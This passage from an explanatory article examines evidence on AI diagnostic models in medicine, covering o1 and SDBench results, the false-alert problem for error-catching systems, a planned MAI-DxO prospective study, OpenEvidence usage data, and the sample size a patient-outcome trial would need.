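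o1's scores on the emergency patients are therefore probably an underestimate of what current models could do with the same notes. Some of its particular mistakes may already be gone. The weakness with images could shrink too, since most of the evidence for it comes from models released in 2025 or earlier.

But a newer model would not remove the experiment's limits. Even if it diagnosed all 76 emergency patients correctly, researchers would still have only two internists to compare it with, and they would not know whether any patient would have received better treatment.

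A model's lead over physicians also depends on whether the physicians can look things up. In SDBench, access to references raised their score from 22% to 36%, so a comparison with doctors who have no references overstates the lead the AI would have in a clinic.

### From diagnosis to catching errors

Rodman told Narang in June 2026 that catching doctors' errors early was the most obvious use of the technology, and that the team had "largely moved on" from this research. An error-catching system would need to be right about when to interrupt as well as about the diagnosis. In the made-up example above, the AI found the right diagnosis for five of the ten misdiagnosed patients. If it also wrongly disputed the diagnosis of one in ten of the other 90, it would send nine false alerts and five useful ones. Doctors might soon stop reading the alerts. A model with a high diagnostic score could still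 be bad at alerting doctors to errors, and none of the benchmarks above measures this directly.

Rodman doesn't expect the models to replace doctors. He told Narang that they are very good at combining information a physician has already selected, and at collecting information from a patient in conversation. But he thinks they are poor at the rest of the work, such as examining the patient, hearing the hesitation in someone's voice, or phoning other people to find out what happened.

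A prospective study by Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess would test part of this. According to EconoTimes, patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. EconoTimes describes the study as planned and gives no start date, but *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that it has already begun, in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital. The study should show whether the system can get useful answers from real people, which SDBench can't show. But if the physicians make their assessments without seeing the AI's, the study won't show whether the AI improves their decisions.

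Many doctors already use AI without that evidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) describes how 950,000 US clinicians used OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Only 13.9% of the queries were about diagnosis. Clinicians asked more often about treatment and management, frequently outside their own specialty. The Harvard and Beth Israel team's few management cases may therefore be closer to how doctors use AI than its many diagnostic ones. The OpenEvidence study did not examine the effect on patients.

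A trial that did measure the effect on patients would have to be large. In the made-up example, an AI system reduced harm from misdiagnosis from 5% of patients to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold, a trial that randomly assigned patients to care with or without the system would need roughly

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.04 \times 0.96)}{(0.05 - 0.04)^2} \approx 6{,}700$$

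patients in each group, or about 13,500 in all. If the doctors in the comparison group were already using a tool like OpenEvidence, the difference would probably be smaller and the trial would have to be larger still.
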